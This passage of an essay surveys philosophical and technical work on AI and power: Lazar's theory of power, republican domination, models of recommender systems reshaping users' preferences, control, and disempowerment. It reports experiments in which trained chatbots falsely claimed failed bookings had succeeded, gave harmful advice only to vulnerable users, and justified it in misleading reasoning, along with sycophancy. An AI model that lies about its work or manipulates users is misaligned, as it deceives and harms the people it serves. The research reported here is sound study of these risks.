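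*Power over* is a relation between two parties. In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob to give her his firm's secrets. She could threaten to have his arm broken, hack into his computer so that it sends her his emails, or show him evidence that society would benefit from the disclosure. In each case she would exercise power over Bob, even in the last, where she only gives him reasons. Power over is therefore much wider than manipulation. The shop's chatbot exercised it over the woman with the broken vacuum cleaner even when it truthfully told her about the brush for pet hair.

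Lazar holds that power needs justifying, most strictly where the stakes are high, but he does not think it is bad in itself. His concept of power is too broad to be useful as an accusation, since it covers telling people the truth, which few people object to.

### Interests, options and beliefs

AI systems affect people's *interests* directly when they help to decide who gets a loan, a visa or bail. The decision can make an applicant's life better or worse without changing what she believes or does.

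They affect *options* by adding, removing or obstructing them. Meta introduced a four-foot boundary around the figures that represent users in its Horizons virtual world, which made it impossible for users to grope one another rather than forbidding it. A chatbot that refuses to generate a celebrity's face also removes an option, at least for someone with no other tool. Lazar also counts creating options as power, for example when a platform suggests a new contact or shows a job advertisement to one person and not another.

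Search engines and recommender systems affect *beliefs and desires*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the companies that ran them mostly seemed to want people to find reliable health information, but they still had to decide what to show first and what to leave out. People disagreed deeply about which information mattered, so no ordering was neutral, and the companies could not avoid having power over their users' beliefs and desires, however well or badly they used it.

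### Degree, scope and concentration

Lazar measures power along three dimensions. One is *degree*, which is how large and reliable its effects on a person are. One of his examples is a leased car that disables itself after a missed payment. If a missed payment carries a $200 penalty and a human debt collector enforces it one time in four, the driver's expected cost is $50. Software that enforces it every time raises that cost to $200 under the same contract.

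*Scope* is how much of a person's life the power affects. A shop's chatbot affects one purchase. An assistant that reads someone's email, books her travel and summarises her news has far greater scope, even if it changes each decision only slightly.

*Concentration* depends on how many people are subject to the same holder of power. Courts in several parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one statistical definition of fairness over another. Previously, such influence was possible only through legislatures and courts.

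Power can be high on one of these measures and low on another. A violent father has great power over one child, while the owner of a search engine has slight power over billions of people. Lazar offers no formula for weighing one measure against another, so his measures work best for comparing similar cases, such as the same company before and after it automates a penalty.

### When tiny effects add up

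Benn and Lazar have argued that influence too weak to matter much to any one person can matter a great deal across a population, most clearly when an electorate is evenly divided. They call this *stochastic manipulation*.

Suppose 10 million people vote independently for A or B, and each is equally likely to choose either. One company's AI system then raises every voter's chance of choosing A from 50% to 50.5%. Each vote either adds one to A's margin or subtracts one, so the average vote now adds 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01, and A's expected margin over 10 million votes is 100,000. Chance alone typically moves the margin by about 3,200 votes (the standard deviation, which is roughly the square root of 10 million). A's expected margin is more than thirty times that, so A is practically certain to win an election in which A and B would otherwise have had equal chances.

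If the system pushed nobody towards B, it changed about 50,000 votes. A received about 5,050,000, so 99 in 100 of A's voters would have chosen A anyway, and none of them can tell whether the system changed her vote. In court, a voter could show at most that the system raised her chance of choosing A by half a percentage point. Even raising each voter's chance to only 50.03% would give A about a 97% chance of winning.

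Real voters follow the same news and talk to one another, so their choices move together. A's expected margin remains 100,000 if the average shift is still half a point, but the result becomes much less certain. The table adds a shared swing, such as the effect of a late scandal, that moves everyone's chance of choosing A up or down by the same amount. It assumes these swings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

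| Standard deviation of the shared swing | Standard deviation of A's margin | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 votes | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 100,000 votes | 84% |
| 2 percentage points | 400,000 votes | 60% |

With shared swings of about two points, the company raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. That is still a lot of influence for one company to have over an election, but it no longer decides the result. Contact between voters can also change the average shift. People the system persuades may persuade their friends, or someone who notices the campaign may turn her friends against it. A rival campaign might cancel the effect, and half a point would make little difference if A were losing by ten. Experiments are needed to show whether AI systems can move voters by even half a point.

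The arithmetic would be the same if the system had influenced people with honest arguments. It shows power, but whether that power is manipulative depends on how the system influenced people and on which definition of manipulation one accepts. Benn and Lazar think each person has only a weak complaint about such slight influence, and they are more concerned that a few people can steer a whole population.

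### Why good results are not enough

Lazar argues that even if the company backs the better candidate and A governs well, the company's power would still be open to objection on three grounds.

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, takes individual freedom to mean protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. People who depend on a platform owner's good intentions run that risk even while the intentions last. Twitter's users saw how quickly a platform's aims can change when the company was sold in 2022.

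Lazar also appeals to social equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as equals and whose institutions reflect this. If one person can shape another's life but not the reverse, their relationship is unequal, however kindly the more powerful one behaves. Another value he appeals to is collective self-determination, which requires that enough people take part in shaping the terms on which they live together. When a handful of executives decide what everyone reads, they set some of those terms without the public taking part.

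The argument from freedom should worry readers who care only about results, because a risk of bad results is a reason to limit power even if the results so far have been good. These readers may not be persuaded by the appeals to equality and self-determination.

Lazar does not conclude that companies should give up all such power. People gain too much from search engines and chatbots to stop using them. Platforms also affect the power that users have over one another, and somebody has to stop some users from harassing others. He accepts that an emergency can justify power that lacks proper authorisation. Outside emergencies, he thinks those who hold power should meet the objections to it by accepting limits and getting authorisation, even if its good results outweigh those objections.

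### What for, how and by whom

Lazar therefore sets three tests. *Substantive justification* concerns what the power is used for and whether those ends are good. *Procedural legitimacy* concerns how the holder uses it. The holder should treat like cases alike, and the people affected should be able to learn why a decision went against them and contest it. Someone should also be able to review the holder's conduct and remove them for persistent abuse. These limits improve decisions and also give the people who can enforce them some power over the holder in return. *Proper authority* concerns who holds the power and whether they have a right to it. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people, preferably through democratic institutions.

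A body can pass two of these tests and fail the third. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. In Lazar's view, the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has no authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's decision.

Lazar's main example of the test of authority comes from the COVID pandemic. Phone apps were meant to identify people whom a patient had been close to but had forgotten or never known by name. The apps seemed likely to work best alongside human contact tracers, but combining the two could create a central database of people's close contacts. Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health, because the apps could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth protocol the two companies had developed. They chose a decentralised design that could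 not support the human tracers' work. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of liberal democracies.

Apple could answer that it was deciding what its own products would do. Lazar accepts in *Lecture I* that people may decide as they like within a domain that is properly theirs, but it is hard to say where such a domain ends. A phone maker can choose the colour of its icons without asking anyone, but a choice that limits how whole countries respond to an epidemic is much closer to governing. Lazar's verdict is therefore plausible for democracies, but it leaves open what the companies should do about governments that would use a database of contacts against their opponents. Apple and Google might have built both designs and let each elected government choose, but once a central database is technically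 possible, other governments can demand it too.

Lazar adds a thought experiment to show that the question of authority arises even without threats or punishments. In Pre-Emptopolis, people spend most of their time in a virtual world whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody can steal, hit anyone or send a forbidden message, so the designers need no police and nobody has to obey. It still matters who gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Chatbot developers hold similar power when they train a model to refuse certain requests. They describe this as making the model safe or aligning it with human values, which at best addresses what the power is for and leaves open who gave them the right to use it.

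### Power that nobody uses

Republican political philosophers go further than Lazar. Their tradition, unrelated to the American party, goes back to ancient Rome and regards even the slave of a kind master as unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. A worker whose employer could fire her for her political opinions but lets her voice them has latitude, though she still speaks only with the employer's permission.

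Pettit holds that an agent interferes when it removes an option, replaces it with another, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Attaching a penalty counts as replacement, and manipulating someone's view of an option counts as misrepresentation. An unchecked power to manipulate people is therefore a form of domination, even if the holder never uses it.

Pettit objects most strongly to power over *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The law need not always provide this protection, because social norms and the prospect of disgrace are sometimes enough to restrain the powerful.

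In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies an earlier version of Pettit's theory to advertising and social media algorithms. In his most minor example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because advertisements might otherwise follow him across devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is strained because Hamilton accepts that interference is unjust only if it is more or less intentional, and no advertiser is trying to ruin a proposal. The man also protects himself easily by browsing privately.

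Hamilton's political examples are stronger. X complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some posts before an election in 2023, and the people affected could not hold X's executives to account. OpenAI cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton grants that this may have been sensible, but a private company made the decision. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* extends the argument beyond online platforms, on the grounds that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that seem more innocent. This is the right place to look if Pettit's condition is to make any difference, since software that decides who gets a job interview may affect a basic liberty, while advice about vacuum cleaners hardly does.

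Lazar rejects the republican view of freedom. He thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is impossible and that trying to would be undesirable, so he prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes the related objection that citizens powerful enough to resist their government, as republican freedom requires, are also powerful enough to dominate any one of their number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination", which is that complaining about domination makes little sense if everyone is always dominated.

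Pettit replies that an existing agent's power to interfere differs from the possibility of such an agent coming into being. Strangers who could in theory gang up on someone do not dominate her, but a café's hostile racist customers dominate a visitor if each knows that the others would back him up in driving the visitor out. To dominate someone, an agent must also know that it has the means to interfere.

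This reply answers the objection for AI companies, whether or not it does for crowds. A company that runs a chatbot already exists, has a chain of command and knows that it can change the chatbot's instructions. But Pettit's condition of knowledge leaves a gap. If ranking software has detected a weakness in users that nobody at the company has noticed, the company does not yet dominate them through that weakness, though it may harm them.

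Lazar and the republicans would disagree about the value of OpenAI's promise that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers. On Lazar's account, the promise makes users freer if the company is likely to keep it, because it lowers the risk of interference. Republicans generally deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For them, the promise makes a difference only once someone outside the company can check and enforce it.

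### Leaving, and choosing a competitor

Unlike slaves, users of a platform can leave by deleting their accounts, but Hamilton replies that leaving often means giving up too much. Google collects data through email and shared documents, so someone who wants to avoid its targeted advertising might have to stop using much of the internet, including what she needs for work. Leaving also does not protect her from a platform's effects on everyone else, since if it sways an election, the winner governs her whether or not she has an account.

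The reply is convincing for email and elections, but much less so for the shop's chatbot, because the customer can go to another shop. Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, objects to relations of inferiority, but holds that they are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when people can easily escape them. On that view, measures that make leaving easier, such as letting users take their data with them, would remove part of the wrong. Hamilton accepts a similar point about smaller measures, such as Apple's option to ask apps not to track a user, which gives the user some power in return.

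A user who can choose between AI companies may still have to choose one of them. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made this complaint about employment. A worker could leave any particular boss, but because a few people owned the land and tools, he could not earn a living without working for one of them. If every good AI assistant belongs to a company that can alter its advice at will, a user who switches is still subject to a company with that power.

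But competition can also change how much power each company has. Under the conditions that Hamilton takes from Pettit, an agent dominates only if it can interfere with impunity, and a company that loses its customers whenever it misleads them cannot. Pettit's allowance for social norms and disgrace supports the same conclusion. However, competition limits a company's power in this way only if customers notice that the company is misleading them, and most of the readers who faced open persuasion in the bookshop experiment reported no bias.

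Published tests would help people choose an assistant, since the differences between models in the airline experiment are large enough to matter to a traveller. Competition also reduces the concentration of power. Ten companies that each nudge a tenth of the electorate in different directions are less likely to decide an election than one company that nudges everybody, though competition helps less if all ten earn their money from the same advertisers.

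### Owner, social structure or machine

Lazar, Hamilton and Pettit write mostly about power held by people and companies, while *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) focuses on AI agents. It argues that an agent without ambitions of its own is not neutral, because it is "a perfect instrument" for whoever chooses its objective, the actions it may take, and the data from which it works out its own authority to act. A human official may delay or refuse an order. If the framework is right, such an agent removes that obstacle and makes the person giving orders more powerful.

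"Perfect" is too strong for current systems. Models differ in how closely they follow the same instruction, so a deployer does not fully control what its chatbot recommends. Much of the power the deployer loses passes to the provider that trained the model.

Other philosophers locate power in the social structure, the network of roles, rules and incentives within which people act. On William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, market forces dominate people because a producer who does not seek the greatest profit loses out to one who does. For example, a video company that let its viewers stop watching at bedtime might lose advertisers to a competitor that kept them watching. Pettit and other republicans reply that structures give agents the means to dominate but do not themselves dominate anyone.

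Facebook's history gives some support to both views. Hamilton cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, rejected proposals to limit inflammatory posts because he feared for the company's profits. But Lazar notes that Zuckerberg also once decided to make the News Feed spread less politically polarising material. Commercial pressure helps explain his choices, but he still had a choice. Lazar sees this as the distinctive feature of power held through algorithms. Like a language or a legal system, a feed shapes the dealings of billions of people, but one person can have it changed at short notice. It is therefore much easier to say who should answer for a feed than who should answer for capitalism.

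*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is the most ambitious defence of the claim that AI systems themselves hold power. It treats certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without requiring them to be conscious or have legal personhood. By its criterion, something is an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Markets do not qualify, because they produce no distinct decisions that anyone can trace to them. The actors hold five kinds of power: economic, authoritative, physical, epistemic (control of data and information) and narrative (influence over how people interpret that information). AI's power is currently most obvious in the last two.

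This criterion seems too easy to meet. Drivers arrange their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily override it, but the power belongs to the city that installed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list further qualities that a traffic light lacks, including opacity and being hard to remove, but one of their own examples weakens their case. In 2020, the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to assign grades, which marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government replaced the algorithm with teachers' assessments. If ministers could discard the algorithm, they held the power over the pupils all along. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe AI's legitimacy as borrowed from the people and institutions that use it.

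Lazar's definition is stricter. Roughly, an AI system has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already meet this definition because of how their developers train them. Anthropic gave Claude a written "constitution", a list of principles that one copy of the model used to rank possible answers so that training could favour the better ones. The first version drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave no order of priority. The model therefore did much of the interpretation itself, and when it refuses a request, it applies a rule whose exact content no employee decided. Lazar adds that the company exercises power at the same time.

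Without that last point, a company could escape blame by building something it cannot predict. A company that releases an unpredictable system still chose to release it and can usually withdraw it. As long as the company can do so, it seems better to regard the model's power as part of the company's. A system that nobody could correct or switch off would be a stronger candidate for holding power of its own.

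Which objections apply also depends on who holds the power. Kolodny thinks that only individual people can rank above or below one another, so he would call it a category mistake to say that a user is inferior to a company. If he is right, the argument from equality applies to Zuckerberg but not to Meta, and presumably not to Claude. Pettit thinks that companies and states can dominate people, because he counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of the world. Some AI systems arguably fit that description. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue instead that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. They think that automated government might even reduce domination by removing officials' discretion and bad moods, as long as citizens have equal influence over whoever runs the system.

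The disagreement becomes sharper if future AI systems are far more capable than people and also kind to them. Robert Sparrow argues that such a system would still dominate humanity, as a kind owner dominates a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether such domination would be so bad. Lazar's answer concerns authority. He doubts that a society that handed its government over to an AI system could still be a society of equals that ruled itself, even if the system governed well. He concludes that researchers should try to prevent anyone from deploying such a system, rather than try to make it benevolent.

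## Formal models of control and manipulation

Formal models show how training could produce a system like the video feed that makes its users lose sleep, even though nobody planned it. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train such systems, engineers choose a score, called the *reward*, and training makes behaviour that earns a higher score more frequent. The engineers decide what counts as success but not how the system achieves it, so training may produce a system that changes people if doing so raises the score.

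### How training can reward changing the user

Suppose a user clicks on half of what a feed shows her when the content is varied. The feed could instead steer her towards predictable tastes by showing more and more videos about a single celebrity feud. For the first ten steps this bores her, and she clicks 40% of the time. After that, her tastes have narrowed and she clicks 90% of the time.

Over 10 steps, steering yields 10 × 0.4 = 4 clicks, against 5 for varied content. Over 100 steps, it yields 4 + (90 × 0.9) = 85 clicks, against 50. The totals are equal at *n* = 12.5 steps, where 4 + 0.9(*n* − 10) = 0.5*n*. Training therefore rewards changing the user if it counts long-run engagement, but not if it counts only the next ten steps.

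Even ten-step training is safe only if her tastes are still varied. If the feed has already steered her for three steps by chance, steering her for ten more gives seven steps with a 40% chance of a click and three with a 90% chance. That averages 5.5 clicks, more than varied content would earn.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first once the system has moved her to the second. A system that maximises reward over a long enough period will change her preferences if the long-run average reward it can earn is higher after the change than without it. In the example, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

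But Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the period does not always solve the problem. Clickbait attracts clicks at first but loses users' trust later, so a system is penalised for it only if the period is long enough to include that loss. This was one reason YouTube explored longer periods. Chatbots have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that affirming replies do well in short-term evaluations even when they encourage risky actions. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates, of which the 2025 GPT-4o update is the best known.

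Pinterest has used rewards for long-term engagement and retention to train systems in several parts of its service, and both improved in its experiments on users, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). One of those rewards is for users taking up things beyond their established interests, the opposite of the narrowing in the example. The calculation shows that long-run training can reward changing people, but the direction of the change depends on what keeps them coming back.

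### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation that designers did not intend in terms of four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The preprint used the first three to define a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The abstract of the published version drops this definition and refers to a lack of consensus.

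A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward, and its arrows run from causes to effects. In the example, one arrow runs from the videos to the user's tastes and another from her tastes to later clicks. This path connects the system's decisions to its reward through her tastes, so the system has an incentive to change her tastes.

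Such a diagram is much harder to draw for a real chatbot, because nobody knows exactly how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, or whether the system represents either as people do. A diagram of the reward can also miss manipulation that a language model has copied from novels and web pages. And an incentive to steer people does not guarantee that a model will do so, since it may never learn during training that steering increases its reward.

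Carroll and colleagues say that a system *intends* a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. One possible test is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the system responds. For example, if steering a user stopped producing clicks and the feed switched to another way of influencing the user that did produce them, the steering was probably intended. However, researchers disagree about what counts as planning, and several proposed tests require knowledge of what the system expects to happen, which is hard to extract from a language model. There are philosophical objections to requiring intent, but without that requirement, a single random action during training could count as manipulation.

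*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It remains central to some current work, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed a system's attempts to change them, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Even designers may not recognise a strategy that their system has learned. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), an early attempt to use these factors to interpret European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

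Carroll and colleagues add that someone who knows about an influence and does not assent to it is being coerced, not manipulated. This seems wrong for a companion chatbot that openly makes a user feel guilty about saying goodnight, because the chatbot removes none of his options and its only threat is that it says it will be unhappy.

Judging whether a system harmed someone requires comparing how she changed with how she would have changed without it. Comparing her with her earlier self would count every change as harm, including what she learned from the news. Researchers still have to decide what "without" means, because she might have used a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each could have left her with different politics. The preprint's definition avoids this problem by leaving harm out, so it also covers software that quietly arranges mathematics exercises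 to build a pupil's confidence.

### Training chatbots on their users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such incentives lead to manipulation in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts across 28 scenarios of four kinds: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

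Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, left out the dangers when users were undecided, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking scenarios, the booking tool failed and users disliked being told. They couldn't see the error message, so the model learned to say it had made the booking.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that most users rewarded good advice and only a few rewarded harmful advice. When just 2% rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

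Safeguards worked poorly, and mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenarios, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored no worse on these tests than before training. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so the reasoning was also a poor guide to its intent.

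The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. It does show how few such users are needed for training to produce harm. It also weakens the idea that short-run training is safe, because the harm appeared in conversations of only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so the long-run case in the click example remains largely untested for chatbots.

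Later experiments found smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Under one training method, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4%. Disinformation in that model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while in the other model's posts it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated shoppers can produce text that appeals to real ones. The comparisons did not show whether the misrepresentations made the descriptions appealing.

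In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether human approval is the main source of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. They measured sycophancy at each training stage of three models whose developers had released every stage. Before any training on preferred and rejected answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. This training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which models learn to continue ordinary text and to imitate sample answers. This suggests that removing approval from training would not remove flattery. The finding is compatible with that of Williams and colleagues, who trained on repeated feedback from the same users the model was being trained to please.

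It also matters whose approval a company uses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements. Ties were the most common result, and people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But when a user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote on answers. In another collection, annotators recruited in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. Chatbot Arena's voters resemble people who tap a thumbs-up more closely than the recruited annotators do.

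Bhattacharjee and colleagues also increased sycophancy without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding memory of users to a chatbot may therefore make it more sycophantic, even if the provider hasn't changed the model.

### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. The goals must not be inevitable outcomes, so nobody controls the sunrise. This definition is broader than one that equates control with steering something towards a goal. Steering another person is the special case in which the goal concerns what that person believes or does.

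Besides setting and revising goals, anyone in control needs a working *control loop* (the cycle of observing, acting and correcting course) and a wide enough range of responses. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called the second of these *requisite variety*, meaning that a controller must have a suitable response to each disturbance that could push it off course. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its *intrinsic variety*, from what it will do, its *effective variety*. A powerful heater that someone has set never to run at full power has more intrinsic variety than effective variety.

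When a controller works through others, their goals must also fit the controller's. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. Enforcing alignment usually reduces the variety of actions available to those being controlled. A chatbot restricted to a script will not embarrass its provider, but it will also fail to answer most questions.

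### Who controls whom

In the earlier example, a man says goodnight to his companion chatbot but stays because it makes him feel guilty. His goal is to be asleep by eleven. He can sense the chatbot's replies, and he can intervene by giving it instructions or closing the app. Closing the app would be enough to meet his goal, so his intrinsic variety is sufficient. The guilt reduces his effective variety, since he could leave but doesn't. Coercion, by contrast, would have removed the option of leaving or attached a penalty to it.

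The provider can sense far more than he can because it has the records of all its users. It can also retrain the chatbot, rewrite its instructions or withdraw it. Even so, it may be unable to keep this particular man awake. Chin and colleagues stress that control depends on who has it and at what level, and compare this to a shepherd moving a flock without directing each sheep. The persuasive chatbots in the bookshop experiment likewise could not make any given reader choose a sponsored book, but they greatly raised the share who did. A company with such a chatbot would have considerable control over its sales figures but only influence over each customer.

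Whether a chatbot itself controls anyone depends on whether it has goals. Chin and colleagues attribute goals to an AI system if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. A chatbot that repeats one sad sentence because training reinforced it is better seen as part of the provider's control loop. A chatbot that tries guilt, then flattery, then a cliffhanger until the user stays in the conversation has its own control loop. However, almost anything a system does reliably can be described as its goal, so under this approach, whether a chatbot has goals depends heavily on who is judging.

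The provider's control over the chatbot can fail as well. Suppose a travel company trained its chatbot as Williams and colleagues did. The company wants travellers to have valid tickets and measures this by thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot earns high ratings by inventing bookings, so the company meets its ratings target without getting travellers valid tickets. The traveller loses control too, because she can't see that her booking failed and has no reason to try another airline. Nobody gains the control that the company and the traveller lose. Chin and colleagues make the more general point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system taking it from them.

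### Which changes are bad, and whose preferences count

None of these models distinguishes good changes from bad ones. The user who clicks on 90% of a narrow feed may have become obsessed with a celebrity feud, or she may have discovered that she loves gardening, and the calculation is the same in both cases. Chin and colleagues also acknowledge that being in control does not make a goal worth having.

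The system may have changed the person's preferences, which makes it hard to solve the problem by letting those preferences decide. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He wants it never to show him conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist, when he wants it always to show them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. The paper compares eight ways to choose which preferences count and finds a flaw in each.

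| Preferences the system serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | It converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Those he has at the end | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Those he has at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Those he would have had without the system | It cannot help him improve on them |
| Those of each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | It may have to do almost nothing |
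| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | It can still favour clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every set he could have, none of which may rate the system worse than its absence | In Bob's case, it can only do nothing |

The mathematics cannot determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count, because the same numbers can describe different situations. Suppose the system gets Bob to exercise, which he hates at first but later would not give up. Most people would then favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

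In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly. Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and its recommender systems could take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking afterwards is a poor safeguard on its own, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would say yes. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but it would have ruled out the exercise, and a company that earns money from every extra hour has little reason to do it.

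## Arguments that AI shifts power to those who control it

Several writers argue that AI will make companies and governments less dependent on people, and that power will pass to whoever controls the systems that do the work instead. A company with little reason to ask its users what they want may still have to listen to its engineers, because they can resign. Governments depend in the same way on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.

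### The argument step by step

Most versions of the argument rest on these claims:

1. Rulers and firms have needed the work and cooperation of many people.
2. Those people had bargaining power because they could refuse.
3. AI can replace much of what they do.
4. Few actors control the strongest AI systems.
5. Power therefore moves to those few actors.

Suppose a hospital's billing clerks bring in $300,000 a day, and they go on strike. Temporary staff can do a third of the work, so the hospital loses $200,000 a day and soon wants to settle. If software can handle 90% of the bills, the hospital loses only $30,000 a day. The clerks still have the right to strike, but the hospital can now wait them out, even if the software is worse at the job than they are.

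Automation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the software does 90% of the work on every bill, but a trained clerk has to finish each one, and the hospital has kept ten clerks. If they strike, no bills go out and the hospital loses all $300,000, or $30,000 per striker, compared with $2,000 before. Each remaining clerk has more leverage than before, though the ninety who lost their jobs no longer have any.

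Workers who remain necessary may do well until the last necessary human task disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified model in which wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages today are poor evidence against the argument.

### Why people who could refuse had power

Much historical evidence supports the claims about dependence and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms need people as workers and as customers, and most customers have money because they work.

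States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make state institutions more inclusive and responsive. Rulers have a reason to build schools if they want a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if they want a motivated army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can disobey. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education contributed to democracy about two generations later. But China has educated hundreds of millions of people without becoming a democracy, so a need for skilled workers is at most one cause among several.

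The closest existing comparison for a state that no longer needs its citizens is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Governments of rentier states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics. The 2026 paper *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* applies the comparison to a state that taxes AI capital instead of wages. It argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

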